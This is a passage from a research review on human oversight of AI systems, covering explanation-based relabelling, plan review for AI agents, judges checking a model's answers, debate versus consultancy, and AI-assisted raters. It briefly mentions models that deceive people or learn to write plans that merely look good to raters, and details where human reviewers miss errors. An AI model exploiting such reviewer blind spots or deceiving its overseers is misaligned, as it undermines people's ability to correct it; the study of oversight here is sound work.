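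These differences are small, though. Each row covers 240 judgments, so about ten different answers would produce the shift between the last two rows. The balance also depends on how often the model was wrong, which may have varied between groups. Ghai and colleagues found that the reasons had a significant effect on label accuracy only when they accounted for how well each person knew the task.

They measured that knowledge by the share of practice profiles a person had judged correctly. Seeing the reasons, rather than only the prediction, made labels more accurate among people who had done well in practice and less accurate among those who had done badly (p = 0.03). When people with less knowledge agreed with the model, they were also more likely to be wrong if they had seen the reasons (p = 0.05). Seeing the reasons had no such effect on how often people were wrong when they disagreed with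 the model. The reasons therefore seem to have led people who knew less to miss corrections, but not to make more unnecessary ones.

Ghai and colleagues had predicted the opposite, that explanations would help most where people lacked knowledge, by making up for it. They think people who knew the task could recognise a bad reason, whereas the others found it persuasive. Suppose a model predicts a high income mostly because someone is married. A person who knows that occupation and education usually matter more will become suspicious, while someone who doesn't know this sees a convincing chart with a long green bar. Although the explanation is faithful, only the first person can use it to find the error.

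### What twelve people per group can support

The effect of task knowledge is plausible, but its size is very uncertain. Ghai and colleagues estimate that the effect of the reasons on a person's label accuracy was 6.7 points more favourable for every ten percentage points that person gained in practice. Given the standard error, the data are consistent with anything from about 1 to 12 points. To plot the effect, the researchers split participants into high and low performers, which left about six of each per group.

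Practice scores are also a rough measure of knowledge. On 20 profiles, someone who would get 65% right in the long run could easily score 55% or 75% by luck. Such noise usually hides an effect like this one rather than creating it. The number of tests is a bigger worry. Ghai and colleagues examined several outcomes, checked whether each depended on the learning stage or on any of three personal characteristics, and removed the combinations that weren't significant. That procedure tends to produce some p-values just below 0.05 even when there is no real effect, and most of their results involving explanations fall between 0.03 and 0.05. The study gives good reason to test the effect of task knowledge in a larger sample, but it is weak evidence for the size of that effect.

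The retrained models didn't differ between the groups, but this is only slightly reassuring. Twenty answers raised the early model's accuracy by 11.7 points when people saw only predictions and by 11.8 when they also saw reasons. The late model barely changed in any group. Ghai and colleagues had chosen that stage because more labels no longer helped, so 20 slightly worse labels could hardly have lowered accuracy noticeably. The model also learned only from the labels, whereas CAIPI and EluciDebug depend on people's feedback about the model's reasons.

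### Trust and comments

The explanations did make people's trust track the model's quality more closely. On a five-point scale, participants who saw the reasons rated their trust at 2.42 for the early model and 2.99 for the late one, while the other groups showed no such increase. Trust that tracks quality could help annotators decide when to stop, as Habibian and colleagues' revealing questions did for people teaching a robot. People who knew nothing about AI trusted the models highly when they saw only the profiles, and much less when they saw the reasons. Yet the group that trusted the early model least also agreed with its predictions most often, so low trust in the model as a whole evidently didn't stop people from accepting its individual answers.

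Participants also rated each explanation, and gave higher ratings when the prediction was right (p < 0.01). A learner could use these ratings as an extra signal. When people rejected a prediction, they tended to rate its explanation higher if the model had been right, though this result was only marginally significant. A rejection with a high rating might therefore be an unnecessary correction that is worth checking. When people accepted a prediction, their ratings didn't distinguish right predictions from wrong ones, so they don't help find missed corrections, which are where the explanations appear to have done harm.

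People who saw the reasons also commented on a wider range of features than people who saw only the prediction, who mostly wrote about the person's job. Of their 258 comments, 142 contained usable feedback. Of these, 81 were about how much weight a feature should have, such as "marital status should be weighted somewhat less". Another 28 asked the model to drop a feature, add one or reverse its direction. CAIPI lets people mark a feature as irrelevant, which covers only some of those 28. Most people wanted to raise or lower a weight. They usually mentioned one feature at a time and rarely said by how much to change it.

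Some of these comments are harder to learn from than they look. One participant was "not sure why females would be rated negatively". They may have meant that sex doesn't predict income, or that a model shouldn't use it even if it does. Removing the feature would be right in the second case but could make the model less accurate on census data. Another participant objected that the model predicted a low income even though every bar pointed to a high one, but they hadn't accounted for the negative base chance. Acting on that comment would change the model to fit a misreading of its explanation.

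Explanations reduced satisfaction among participants who said they didn't enjoy thinking hard, and increased the workload of those who had some experience with AI. Ghai and colleagues suggest that the experienced participants may have examined the explanations more carefully.

### Whether the order of errors matters

A model that improves during training makes most of its mistakes early on. If people's first impressions of the model affect how they treat its later answers, the order in which they see its explanations could affect their corrections. Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021) found such an effect in *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance*. They had 110 students use a search tool to check whether kitchen staff in 30 cooking videos were following a list of rules. The tool recognised some things reliably, such as carrots, and others badly, such as pineapples.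 Half the students started with rules that showed the tool's strengths, and half with rules that showed its weaknesses.

Students who saw the strengths first got significantly more of the rules wrong, apparently because they had come to rely on the tool. Those who saw the weaknesses first made fewer mistakes but underestimated what the tool did well. About half of each group also saw explanations, which showed the relevant segments of the video and what the tool had detected in them. The explanations had no significant effect on errors and didn't remove the effect of order. They made students more confident that they could predict the tool's answers, but the students' predictions were no better (59.9% right with explanations and 60.1% without).

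Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025), in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, argue that this task was too unlike real explanation-based correction, because the students chose what to look at and couldn't correct the tool. In their own experiments, 713 people in total saw heavily blurred photographs that each contained a face. The explanation was a box showing where a face detector had supposedly found the face. Participants had six seconds to confirm the box or drag it to the right place. There was no real detector, so the researchers could control exactly when the box was wrong.

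In the first experiment, 359 people each checked 40 photographs, and 60% of the detector's boxes were right. For one group, the detector improved from 40% right in the first half to 80% in the second. For another it fell from 80% to 40%, and for the third it stayed constant. The quality of the corrections was almost identical across the groups, with people's boxes covering 75–76% of the correct area on average. Ratings of the detector's accuracy and trustworthiness didn't differ either.

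Order had only one clear effect, on misplaced boxes in the hardest photographs. Among people who had seen most of the errors early, the final boxes overlapped the detector's by 19%, compared with 24% in the other two groups. Even a perfect corrector would have had an overlap of 12.5%, because half of the misplaced boxes partly covered the face. Seeing the errors early therefore removed close to half of the overlap above that level.

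In the second experiment, 354 people did two sessions and believed that the detector had been updated in between. Its accuracy in the first session was 40%, 60% or 80%, depending on the group, and the second session was the same for everyone. The first session had no significant effect on how much people agreed with the detector in the second. Participants' boxes covered 78% of the correct area in all three groups. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people may reset their expectations when they hear that a model has changed. They conclude that order effects aren't a serious obstacle to correcting models through their explanations.

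Although the average was high, people covered only 62% of the correct area on hard photographs, compared with 88% on easy ones. When the detector's box was already right in a hard photograph, people's final boxes overlapped it by only 67%, so they moved many boxes that they should have left alone. Everyone in these experiments saw explanations, so the results can't show whether the explanations helped or hurt.

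In both studies, early errors made people less inclined to accept later ones. The size of the effect may have differed because checking an answer took more effort in one study than in the other. Trusting the tool saved Nourani and colleagues' students from watching a lot of video, while Pesenti and colleagues' participants could check a box by looking at the photograph. An annotator judging a stranger's income can't check the answer that way, so the face experiments don't rule out anchoring among annotators who lack the knowledge to judge the model's reasons.

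## People who review an AI agent's plan before it acts

A person who reviews an AI agent's plan can't check the result, because the agent hasn't done anything yet. Agents that book travel, write code or fill in spreadsheets often begin by listing the steps they intend to take, and the user approves or edits the list. Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, note that coding tools such as Claude Code and Cursor now have a "plan mode" for this. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a web-browsing agent with editable plans and gives several reasons for the user and agent to plan together. Users can clear up an ambiguous request, add what they know about the task, and then watch the agent less closely while it works. Watching less closely is safe only if they have already caught the plan's mistakes.

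### Six everyday tasks

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how well people catch mistakes in an AI agent's plan. In the study, 248 online participants used an agent for six tasks in a simulated environment. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than current models. It turned each task request into a numbered plan with up to three levels of detail.

About half of the participants (121) could rewrite, add, delete or split steps in the plan before the agent acted. The other 127 had to accept the plan as it was. The agent then converted each top-level step into a single action, such as a call to a banking service. About half of each group could also check every action and approve it, tell the agent what to change, or specify a different action. Nobody could go back to the plan once execution had begun. Participants earned small bonuses for good plans and correct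 results.

He and colleagues chose three tasks for which the agent's first plan was flawed and three for which it was sound. In the currency task, the plan put buying euros and selling dollars into one top-level step, so the agent would buy the euros and never sell the dollars. The credit-card plan lacked a step to look up the full card number. The TV-repair plan ended with a step to notify the user, but the agent had no action for doing that. The researchers scored plans from 1 to 5, with 5 for a plan that covered the whole request in enough detail.

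| Task | Score of first plan | Trusted first plan (no editing) | Score with editing | Right result, no editing | Right result, editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | 2 | 80–89% | 2.3–2.4 | 0% | 10–13% |
| Card payment | 3 | 79–89% | 2.9 | 72–78% | 66–75% |
| TV repair | 3 | 90–97% | 2.7–2.9 | 42–44% | 36–52% |
| Alarm | 5 | 94–97% | 4.3–4.8 | 89–95% | 75–82% |
| Flight | 5 | 84–87% | 4.6–4.8 | 91–98% | 90–92% |
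| Trip to Japan | 5 | 81% | 4.6–4.7 | 6–23% | 3–22% |

Each range covers two groups, one that could check the agent's actions and one that couldn't.

### Repairing flawed plans and damaging sound ones

Editing significantly improved only the currency plan. About 14 of the 121 people who could edit that plan ended up with both exchanges done, compared with none of the people who couldn't. Most of the 121 therefore missed the correction, even though the tutorial had explained that each top-level step produces one action. Editing made no significant difference to the card plan and made the TV-repair plan worse.

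Editing also made all three sound plans worse on average. In the alarm task, the user wants an alarm at 7:30 every weekday morning, except on Thursday, when it should ring at 8:00 in the evening. The agent's plan sets all five morning alarms, cancels Thursday's and adds the evening one. A reviewer might think it pointless to set an alarm and then cancel it, and so delete the cancellation. The user would then get two alarms on Thursday. With editing, the share of correct results in this task fell from about 92% to 78%.

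As with relabelling, editing helps only if the system is wrong often enough. If the currency and alarm tasks were typical, editing would raise success by about 12 percentage points on flawed plans and lower it by about 14 on sound ones, so it would help overall only if more than half of all plans were flawed. Two hand-picked tasks are too few to establish that threshold, but newer models do produce fewer flawed plans. In *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026), several models wrote 200 plans each. GPT-3.5 Turbo produced 51 faulty plans and 16 that the system couldn't read, while GPT-5-mini produced 5 faulty ones.

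People considered the tasks with flawed plans riskier, so the tasks' subject matter may explain some of the difference in results between flawed and sound plans. Every group judged the agent's plans, so the experiment tests the effect of letting people edit a plan but doesn't test the effect of showing them one.

Even a sound plan can lead to a wrong result, as about a third of the plans that scored 5 did. In the Japan task, the agent usually chose an itinerary that conflicted with the request. People couldn't tell this from the plan because it only included a step for choosing an itinerary. Those who could check each action and correct the itinerary got the right result only 22–23% of the time, compared with 3–6% for the others. He and colleagues conclude that involvement during execution helps more consistently than involvement during planning.

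### Trust in plausible plans

He and colleagues also asked participants whether they trusted each plan to lead to a correct outcome. They counted trust as calibrated if someone trusted a plan that scored 5 or distrusted one that scored lower. Someone who trusted all six original plans would be calibrated for half of them, and average calibration was 50% or 51% in every group. People who couldn't edit the plans trusted 87% of the flawed ones and 87% of the sound ones, based on a calculation from the published figures.

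Being able to edit the plans didn't improve calibration, but it lowered people's confidence in the plans and made the work more mentally demanding and frustrating. He and colleagues suggest that the flawed plans misled people because they were clearly structured and covered most of the request. One participant wrote that they "mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)".

The calibration measure has a weakness, because it compares people's answers about outcomes with a score for plans. The card plan counted as flawed but, unedited, led to the right result at least 72% of the time, so many of the people who trusted it were right about the outcome. The Japan plan had the opposite problem, with a good score but poor results. The currency task gives the clearest evidence of misplaced trust, since 80–89% of people trusted a plan that never worked unedited.

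People's preferences between plans may be no better as feedback. *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (2025) reports that people were about equally successful with plans they preferred and plans they didn't. Their preferences were strongly linked to surface features such as brevity and similarity to the question. Training an agent on such preferences would partly teach it to write plans that look good.

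Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced defects. Participants readily noticed defects that made a check fail visibly, but often missed silent ones while feeling confident. All flaws in a plan are silent until someone tries the plan out, because no check has been run that could fail.

### Correcting one step at a time

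Some interfaces let people correct a single step of a model's displayed reasoning, and the system then has to redo the later steps. According to *Deep Interaction* (2026), flawed reasoning typically begins correctly, has clear errors in the middle, and then continues with a strategy that may be sound but builds on those errors.

Schröppel (2026), in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured how well such corrections work. Eighty people each checked a model's solutions to four math word problems, and two of the solutions were wrong. When they found a mistake, they described the correction at that step, and the model kept the earlier steps and redid the rest. One group saw ordinary step-by-step reasoning, while the other saw self-contained steps with labelled goals and premises and could click to see which steps depended on which.

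People found the structured version easier to use and more useful, but it didn't improve their corrections. They judged 62% of the solutions correctly, compared with 68% for ordinary reasoning. Approving everything would have scored 50%. Their feedback led to a right answer 36% of the time, compared with 60% for ordinary reasoning. Neither difference was significant, and the second comparison covers only the people who spotted at least one of the two wrong solutions, 13 of the 37 with the structured version and 24 of the 43 with the ordinary one. The structured reasoning was about three times as long, and Schröppel suggests that the extra length may have cancelled out its benefits.

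*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Nguyen, 2025) tested 125 people, who detected 73.5% of errors in ordinary reasoning and between 80.6% and 85.6% with three interactive versions. The best version showed the reasoning as a graph. The right display can therefore help people find mistakes, though finding a mistake is only the first part of correcting it. Both studies compared one display of reasoning with another, so they don't show whether people would do better or worse with the answer alone.

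Giving people more editing tools doesn't necessarily improve their repairs. He, Kim and colleagues asked 13 people at a research lab to repair plans that could contain errors and obtain a correct answer. The plans appeared as diagrams of linked subtasks. When people could only comment on the whole plan or edit it by hand, 71.2% of their final answers were right. When they could also revise a selected part, merge steps or split them, 63.5% were right, a difference of about four answers out of 52. In both cases, the repaired plans contained nearly all the essential steps, so many of the wrong answers came from plans that looked complete. As sessions went on, tired participants began accepting plausible results without checking them.

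Even an accurate correction can fail if the model carries it out badly. In a separate test without participants, He, Kim and colleagues gave a model broken plans and instructions for repairing them. On mathematical problems, the repaired plans led to the right answer 84% of the time when the model rewrote the whole plan, but only 54.5% when it rewrote a selected part without seeing the rest. For plans with a missing step, the figures were 86% and 13%. Researchers who looked only at final results would blame some of these failures on the reviewer.

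People may also edit a plan without meaning to correct it. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) describes people who changed a plan as an experiment. One removed the second part of an instruction to see whether the agents could manage the first part alone. A system that treated this edit as a correction would wrongly learn that the user no longer wanted the second part.

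### A sound plan for the wrong goal

He et al. scored plans against the request as written. But a plan lists only what the agent will do, not why, so a reviewer can check it carefully and still miss a mistake in the agent's objective.

Their flight task shows how this could happen. The user has an important meeting next Wednesday and asks for a morning flight from London to Amsterdam tomorrow, returning tomorrow night. The agent plans to find and book the outbound flight, then the return. The plan scored 5 and doesn't mention the meeting. Suppose the meeting is in Amsterdam, a week away, and the user wrote "tomorrow" by mistake. The agent has taken the goal to be a day trip, when the user wants to attend the meeting. A reviewer who checks the cities, times and order of steps against the request will approve the plan, and the user will be back in London days before the meeting.

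If the agent had added "Goal: a day trip tomorrow, separate from next Wednesday's meeting", the user would probably have noticed the mistake. This assumes that the stated goal is the one the agent is acting on. Stating the goal helps most when the reviewer is the user, because a hired annotator wouldn't know where the meeting was and might find the goal reasonable.

Kumar and colleagues found some evidence that people express more requirements when asked about their goals than when shown a plan. In their study, 24 people each made one spreadsheet with a plan mode and one without, for open-ended tasks such as a household budget. Before presenting a plan, the agent asked clarifying questions, for instance about income sources and the period to cover. People answered 88 of the 99 questions, and these answers supplied 44% of all the requirements they expressed. Seeing the plan prompted about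 8%, and only 10 of the 24 people changed the first plan, but the questions came first, so people had less left to say when they saw it. The finished spreadsheets were similar with and without the plan mode, although people preferred having it. Since the tasks had no single right answer, the study couldn't measure whether the questions prevented mistakes.

An agent can also state its assumptions in the plan itself. *Waypoint* (2026) has coding agents review a finished plan to make hidden assumptions explicit. The agents must also write each success criterion as either a command with an expected result or something for a person to judge. For the flight, a command could confirm that the agent had booked the right route for tomorrow, but the user would have to judge whether tomorrow was the right day. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners,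 similarly recommends that permission systems separate what an agent may do from what the user asked for.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested an interface that lists a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The 12 participants reviewed work the agent had already finished. They found errors faster with this interface than with the agent's usual record of its steps, but were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were also more confident that the agent was right. Twelve people are too few to rule out a useful gain in accuracy. In an earlier study by the same team, people who accepted wrong answers often explained that the agent's process was "reasonable". A stated objective could reassure people in the same way.

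Users may also change their minds after approving an objective. In the team's first study, another 12 people could edit the agent's plan and take over its browser, yet 16 of 31 attempts at the assigned tasks ended with an incorrect result. Participants often changed their idea of a correct result as the agent worked, and some changed the plan after the agent first gave a final answer.

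## Judges who know that a language model is usually right

A reviewer who accepts every answer from a model that is right 75% of the time will also be right 75% of the time, and one who tries to judge each answer may do worse. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested in two experiments whether people could do better. They told participants that the model was usually but not always right, and gave half of them extra help in judging its answers. Neither kind of help significantly raised overall accuracy, and people did no better than the model alone.

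### Two arguments before a conversation

In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language that very few people speak. Each person got three questions that the model had answered correctly when asked directly beforehand, and one that it had got wrong. Participants gave a probability for each answer before and after discussing the question with the model. They typically spent about seven minutes on a question and couldn't look anything up. Half of them also read two model-written arguments before the conversation, one for each answer.

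People's accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, which was still significantly below the model's own 75% (p = 0.007).

| | Conversation only | Two arguments first |
|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 69% | 73% |
| Difference from the model's 75% | p = 0.003 | p = 0.37 |
| Final belief in the model's answer, for someone starting at 50% | 83% | 74% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.329 | 0.376 |

The third row shows the average change in log-odds as probabilities. People who had read both arguments moved less towards the model's answer than the other group did. They were also more accurate on the questions the model had got wrong (p < 0.001). Palod and colleagues' participants similarly accepted fewer wrong answers after reading arguments for and against them.

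These results aren't equally well supported. Recchia and colleagues had predicted that the arguments would improve overall accuracy and raise the probability people gave to the right answer, but found no significant effect on either. The smaller movement towards the model appeared in an analysis they had planned for a different prediction. The gain on questions the model got wrong came from an exploratory analysis, so it needs confirming in a new experiment.

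The model was wrong on only a quarter of the questions, so a real gain on those questions could easily be too small to notice in overall accuracy. If the arguments raised accuracy by 16 percentage points when the model was wrong and had no effect otherwise, overall accuracy would rise by 4 points. The two groups did differ by 4 points, but with 384 answers in each, that difference could also be chance.

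The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability someone gave an answer and 1 if the answer was right or 0 if it was wrong. Giving 90% to an answer scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. The paper doesn't state which of the two common scales it uses, so only the comparison between groups is informative. The group that read both arguments had significantly worse scores (p = 0.006). Recchia and colleagues suggest that the other group benefited from deferring confidently to a model that was usually right, and that this might not happen with a less accurate model.

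It is also unclear which model wrote the arguments. GPT-3.5 held the conversations, but the main text attributes the arguments to GPT-4 and an appendix attributes them to ChatGPT 3.5. If GPT-4 wrote them, some of their benefit could have come from a stronger model's knowledge rather than from seeing both sides. Having one model write both arguments may also favour one side. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that models argue more persuasively for positions that match their prior beliefs, so the more persuasive argument may be the one that defends the model's mistake.

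The published figures allow a rough count of missed and unnecessary corrections. The model's direct answer was wrong on 192 of the 768 questions people saw. They got 72 of these right, so they missed about 62% of its errors. Their overall accuracy implies that they got about 100 of the other 576 questions wrong, or 18%, so they introduced more errors than they fixed. The model sometimes gave a different answer in conversation from its direct answer, so in some of these cases people were agreeing with what it told them.

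### Twenty minutes of online research

Seven minutes without outside sources isn't much time to evaluate a legal argument. For the second experiment, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 questions over several weeks. The questions covered the same areas, except that Lojban translation replaced grammar. Participants gave their probabilities, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and gave new probabilities. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without AI tools, before giving their final probabilities. GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time.

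Half the participants also got six questions to research, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. Final accuracy was 73% with these questions and 74% without them (p = 0.19). This time the help made no significant difference even when the model was wrong. In a planned secondary analysis, people with the research questions improved slightly less during a task (p = 0.01).

The quality of the research questions may partly explain this result. Experts judged that only about 40% of the questions for the 12 problems GPT-4 had got wrong were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. The payment scheme may also have mattered. Among the first 67 people, those with the research questions did significantly worse, with an accuracy of 72% compared with 74% for those without them. The other 39 people had clearer instructions and a $15 bonus for almost every right answer, and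 the difference disappeared. But 39 people are too few to show that the bonus was the reason.

People in both groups became more confident in the model's answer after their research, even when that answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. They suggest that people became more confident whenever they found support for any of the model's claims, even if the claim had little to do with the final answer.

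One of the Lojban questions shows how this could happen. Participants had to choose the better translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The two options differed only in the word for "cry", which meant weeping in one and crying out in the other. GPT-4 went through the sentence piece by piece, starting with the words for "At the funeral, I". Someone who looked those words up and found the translation correct might trust the whole answer more. But both options begin with the same words, so checking them doesn't show which option is right.

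By Bayes' rule, a check should change the odds between answers A and B as follows:

new odds = old odds × P(the claim checks out if A is right) / P(the claim checks out if B is right)

For the funeral phrase, the two probabilities are equal, so the odds should stay the same. Suppose a judge starts at 3 to 1 in favour of the model's answer (75%) and wrongly multiplies the odds by 1.5 for each irrelevant claim they confirm. After three such claims, the odds are about 10 to 1 (91%). A longer explanation gives the judge more of these claims to confirm.

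The experiment doesn't establish that confirmation bias was the cause. The questions GPT-4 gets wrong may also be the ones where online sources mislead people. To rule this out, researchers would need to compare people who research the same questions with and without seeing the model's answer. Recchia and colleagues had ten people research the questions without any AI help, but report only their overall accuracy, which was 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers, and two others scored 50% and 58%. The researchers didn't assign people to this group at random, and it is too small to show that seeing the answers lowered anyone's score. Everyone else saw GPT-4's reasoning along with its answer, so the experiment also can't show how much of the rise in confidence came from the reasoning.

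### What people knew that the model didn't

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports a much more encouraging result from an earlier experiment. People answered multiple-choice questions with help from an unreliable chat model. Some questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects, and others from QuALITY, a reading test about short stories. For each QuALITY question, people had only five minutes to consult the story.

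| | People alone | Model, asked directly | Model, best prompting | People with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 57% | 57% | 66% | 75% |
| QuALITY | 49% | 59% | 67% | 77% |

People working with the model clearly did better than people alone or the model alone. Bowman and colleagues reported that these people cross-examined the model, asked it for individual facts and restarted conversations to look for inconsistencies.

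Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that answers on MMLU were more often wrong after longer conversations. People sent an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong (p = 0.013). In a second dataset from the same team, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8 (p < 0.001). Recchia and colleagues think many participants answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest.

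Accepting the answers of a model that is usually right could explain the whole gain on MMLU. Someone who knows 43% of the answers and guesses the others from four options would score 57% alone. If they instead accepted the model's answer whenever they didn't know, and the model were right 57% of the time on those questions too, they would score 75%. That is almost exactly the score Bowman and colleagues measured, and people could reach it without spotting any errors in the model's reasoning.

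The advantage shrinks as models improve because there are fewer questions that only the person can answer. In the example, the person adds 18 percentage points to the model's score. With a model that is right 90% of the time, they would add only 4. Once the model can answer every question the person can, they add nothing. Recchia and colleagues chose questions that their participants knew little about, so this strategy could hardly have helped them.

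The reanalysis is exploratory, and the original results come from only four people per task, after Bowman and colleagues removed a fifth person from each group for doing too well without help. Harder questions also tend to lead to longer conversations, so the pattern doesn't show that questioning the model made answers worse. On QuALITY, conversation length had no clear relationship with accuracy. People there could ask the model for a quotation and look it up in the story, so they didn't have to rely only on its arguments. Selective deference therefore explains Bowman and colleagues' result less well on QuALITY than on MMLU.

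### Debates before human judges

The two arguments in Recchia and colleagues' first experiment were a very short version of debate, a proposed method of scalable oversight in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge can question the adviser. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept a model's answer is in much the same position as the judge in a consultancy.

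Early experiments mostly favoured debate. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) found that judges were right 84% of the time after debates between people and 74% of the time with a single human adviser, but found no difference when GPT-4 played these roles. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used stronger AI debaters and reported that people were right 88% of the time after debates, 78% with a single adviser and 60% without help. In both studies the debaters and advisers could quote from a story the judge couldn't read, so judges got facts as well as arguments.

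The adviser in these studies also argued for the wrong answer half the time, so judges who always deferred to it would have scored 50%. Michael and colleagues chose this as a worst case and acknowledged that a real model may be right more often. This error rate makes debate look better than it would if the adviser were usually right.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used the same design with claims about COVID-19. Half of its 68 judges had mainstream views about the disease and half had sceptical ones. Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after they questioned two AI debaters, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with a single adviser (consultancy). Debate also gave better Brier scores (0.231 instead of 0.335). Most of debate's advantage came from judges with mainstream views, who gave up a right answer in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of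 consultancies. Among sceptics, the difference in accuracy between debate and consultancy wasn't significant.

Rahman and colleagues' detailed results allow an estimate of how accurate judges would be with a better adviser. Judges ended up right in about 84% of sessions when the adviser was right and 37% when it was wrong. If the adviser had been right 75% of the time and judges had responded in the same way, their accuracy would have been about 72%. That is slightly higher than with debate, but lower than the 75% they would get by always agreeing with the adviser. Judges who knew that the adviser was usually right would probably trust it more, which would help on most questions and hurt on the rest.

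*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) found a similar trade-off in an experiment with AI judges, in which the stronger model chose which answer to defend. Judges did slightly better with a single adviser than with a debate when the model chose correctly, but much worse when it chose wrongly. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which human judges did better with a method of this kind than with a modern model arguing for its own preferred answer.

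In the largest of these human studies, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had 507 people judge claims about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. They recruited roughly equal numbers of people with right and wrong general beliefs about each topic, so that prior knowledge wouldn't favour one method. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). Consultancy left accuracy about the same (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

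The debate group started 10 points lower, however, so its larger improvement somewhat overstates the difference between the methods. Going by the percentages, about 92 people judged debates and 80 took part in consultancies. With groups of that size, the gap in final accuracy could be due to chance. An accuracy of 57.6% is also not much better than the 50% expected from guessing between two options.

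Combining several judges helped more. When Carro and colleagues weighted people's votes by their confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Across the debate and group-discussion conditions, individual judges were right 61% of the time after reading a debate, and 75% of the time when their confidence was at least 85 out of 100. Only 28% of judgments met that threshold, so a developer who kept only those judgments would need several times as many judges. Weaker AI models mostly didn't benefit from judging the debates, which is a concern for training methods that replace human judges with AI ones.

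Debate depends on true answers being easier to defend than false ones, and the evidence for this is mixed. In Khan and colleagues' debates, the side with the right answer had an advantage, which grew as the debaters became more persuasive. But when judges heard from only one adviser, making that adviser more persuasive lowered their accuracy. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found little advantage for the truth when a single AI adviser discussed reasoning questions with people, and only when people were already very confident in their own answer. Khan and colleagues' debaters could support their claims with verified quotations, which may explain much of the difference.

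### When questioning exposes a contradiction

Supporters of human oversight can reply that a judge who questions a model well can expose its mistakes, and that this skill doesn't show up in average results. Recchia and colleagues' first experiment offers some evidence. They read the 72 conversations in which people reached the right answer although the model's direct answer had been wrong. In 40 of them, people drew out contradictions, combined what they learned from different questions to work out the answer, or did both. In another 20, the model supported the right answer during the conversation without clearly contradicting itself. The remaining 12 included slips, lucky guesses and one person who already knew the answer.

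One participant's approach even seemed to improve the model. The researchers showed GPT-3.5 this person's conversations as examples to imitate, and its accuracy on 72 similar questions rose from 75% to 84.9%. They suspect that the long exchanges mainly gave the model more chances to reconsider, as asking it to reason step by step would. This was also the best result from 192 participants, so luck may have contributed.

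The 40 conversations show that questioning the model can work, but not that it does more good than harm. They are only 21% of the cases in which the model's direct answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues didn't analyse the roughly 100 cases in which people ended up wrong although the model's direct answer was right. Some of those people may have found a contradiction too, but drawn the wrong conclusion. All the participants had also read advice on questioning the model, based on what had worked for Bowman and colleagues' participants, so the 71% already reflects some coaching.

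Explanations may also discourage follow-up questions. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, people were less likely to want to ask one when the model's answer came with an explanation.

Practice would help only if judges could find out when they were wrong. Jones and colleagues gave people a series of conversations with an AI adviser that was either always right or always wrong. People who saw the correct answer after each conversation learned to tell the difference and followed the good adviser 67% of the time and the bad one 21%. People who didn't see the answers followed the good adviser 38% of the time and the bad one 48%. Bowman and colleagues' participants saw the right answer after every question. People who supervise a model on problems nobody can yet solve will have no right answers to learn from.

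Better models may also contradict themselves less. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would probably fail with a model that consistently holds a false belief or is good at deceiving people.

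## Raters given AI evidence, critiques or explanations

Developers pay people, usually called raters, to judge a language model's outputs, then train the model on the ratings. In the most common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model learns to predict the ratings, and the language model then learns to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. If raters miss an error, training rewards it. The judges in Recchia and colleagues' study had to evaluate a model's argument for its own answer. An AI system can also give raters a list of possible faults, or evidence without a conclusion.

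### Checking facts with an AI assistant

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) tested how different kinds of help affect raters. It aims at scalable oversight, which it calls amplified oversight. Raters had to decide whether individual sentences were accurate. The 1,918 sentences came from answers that Google's Gemini chatbot had given to real users. Three trained fact-checkers had judged each sentence, and their majority verdict counted as the right answer.

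The assistant was a version of Gemini trained to check facts. It split a sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, discarded badly formatted runs and took the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of the remaining runs that gave that verdict. For example, if 20 of 33 remaining runs gave the verdict "accurate", the confidence was 61%.

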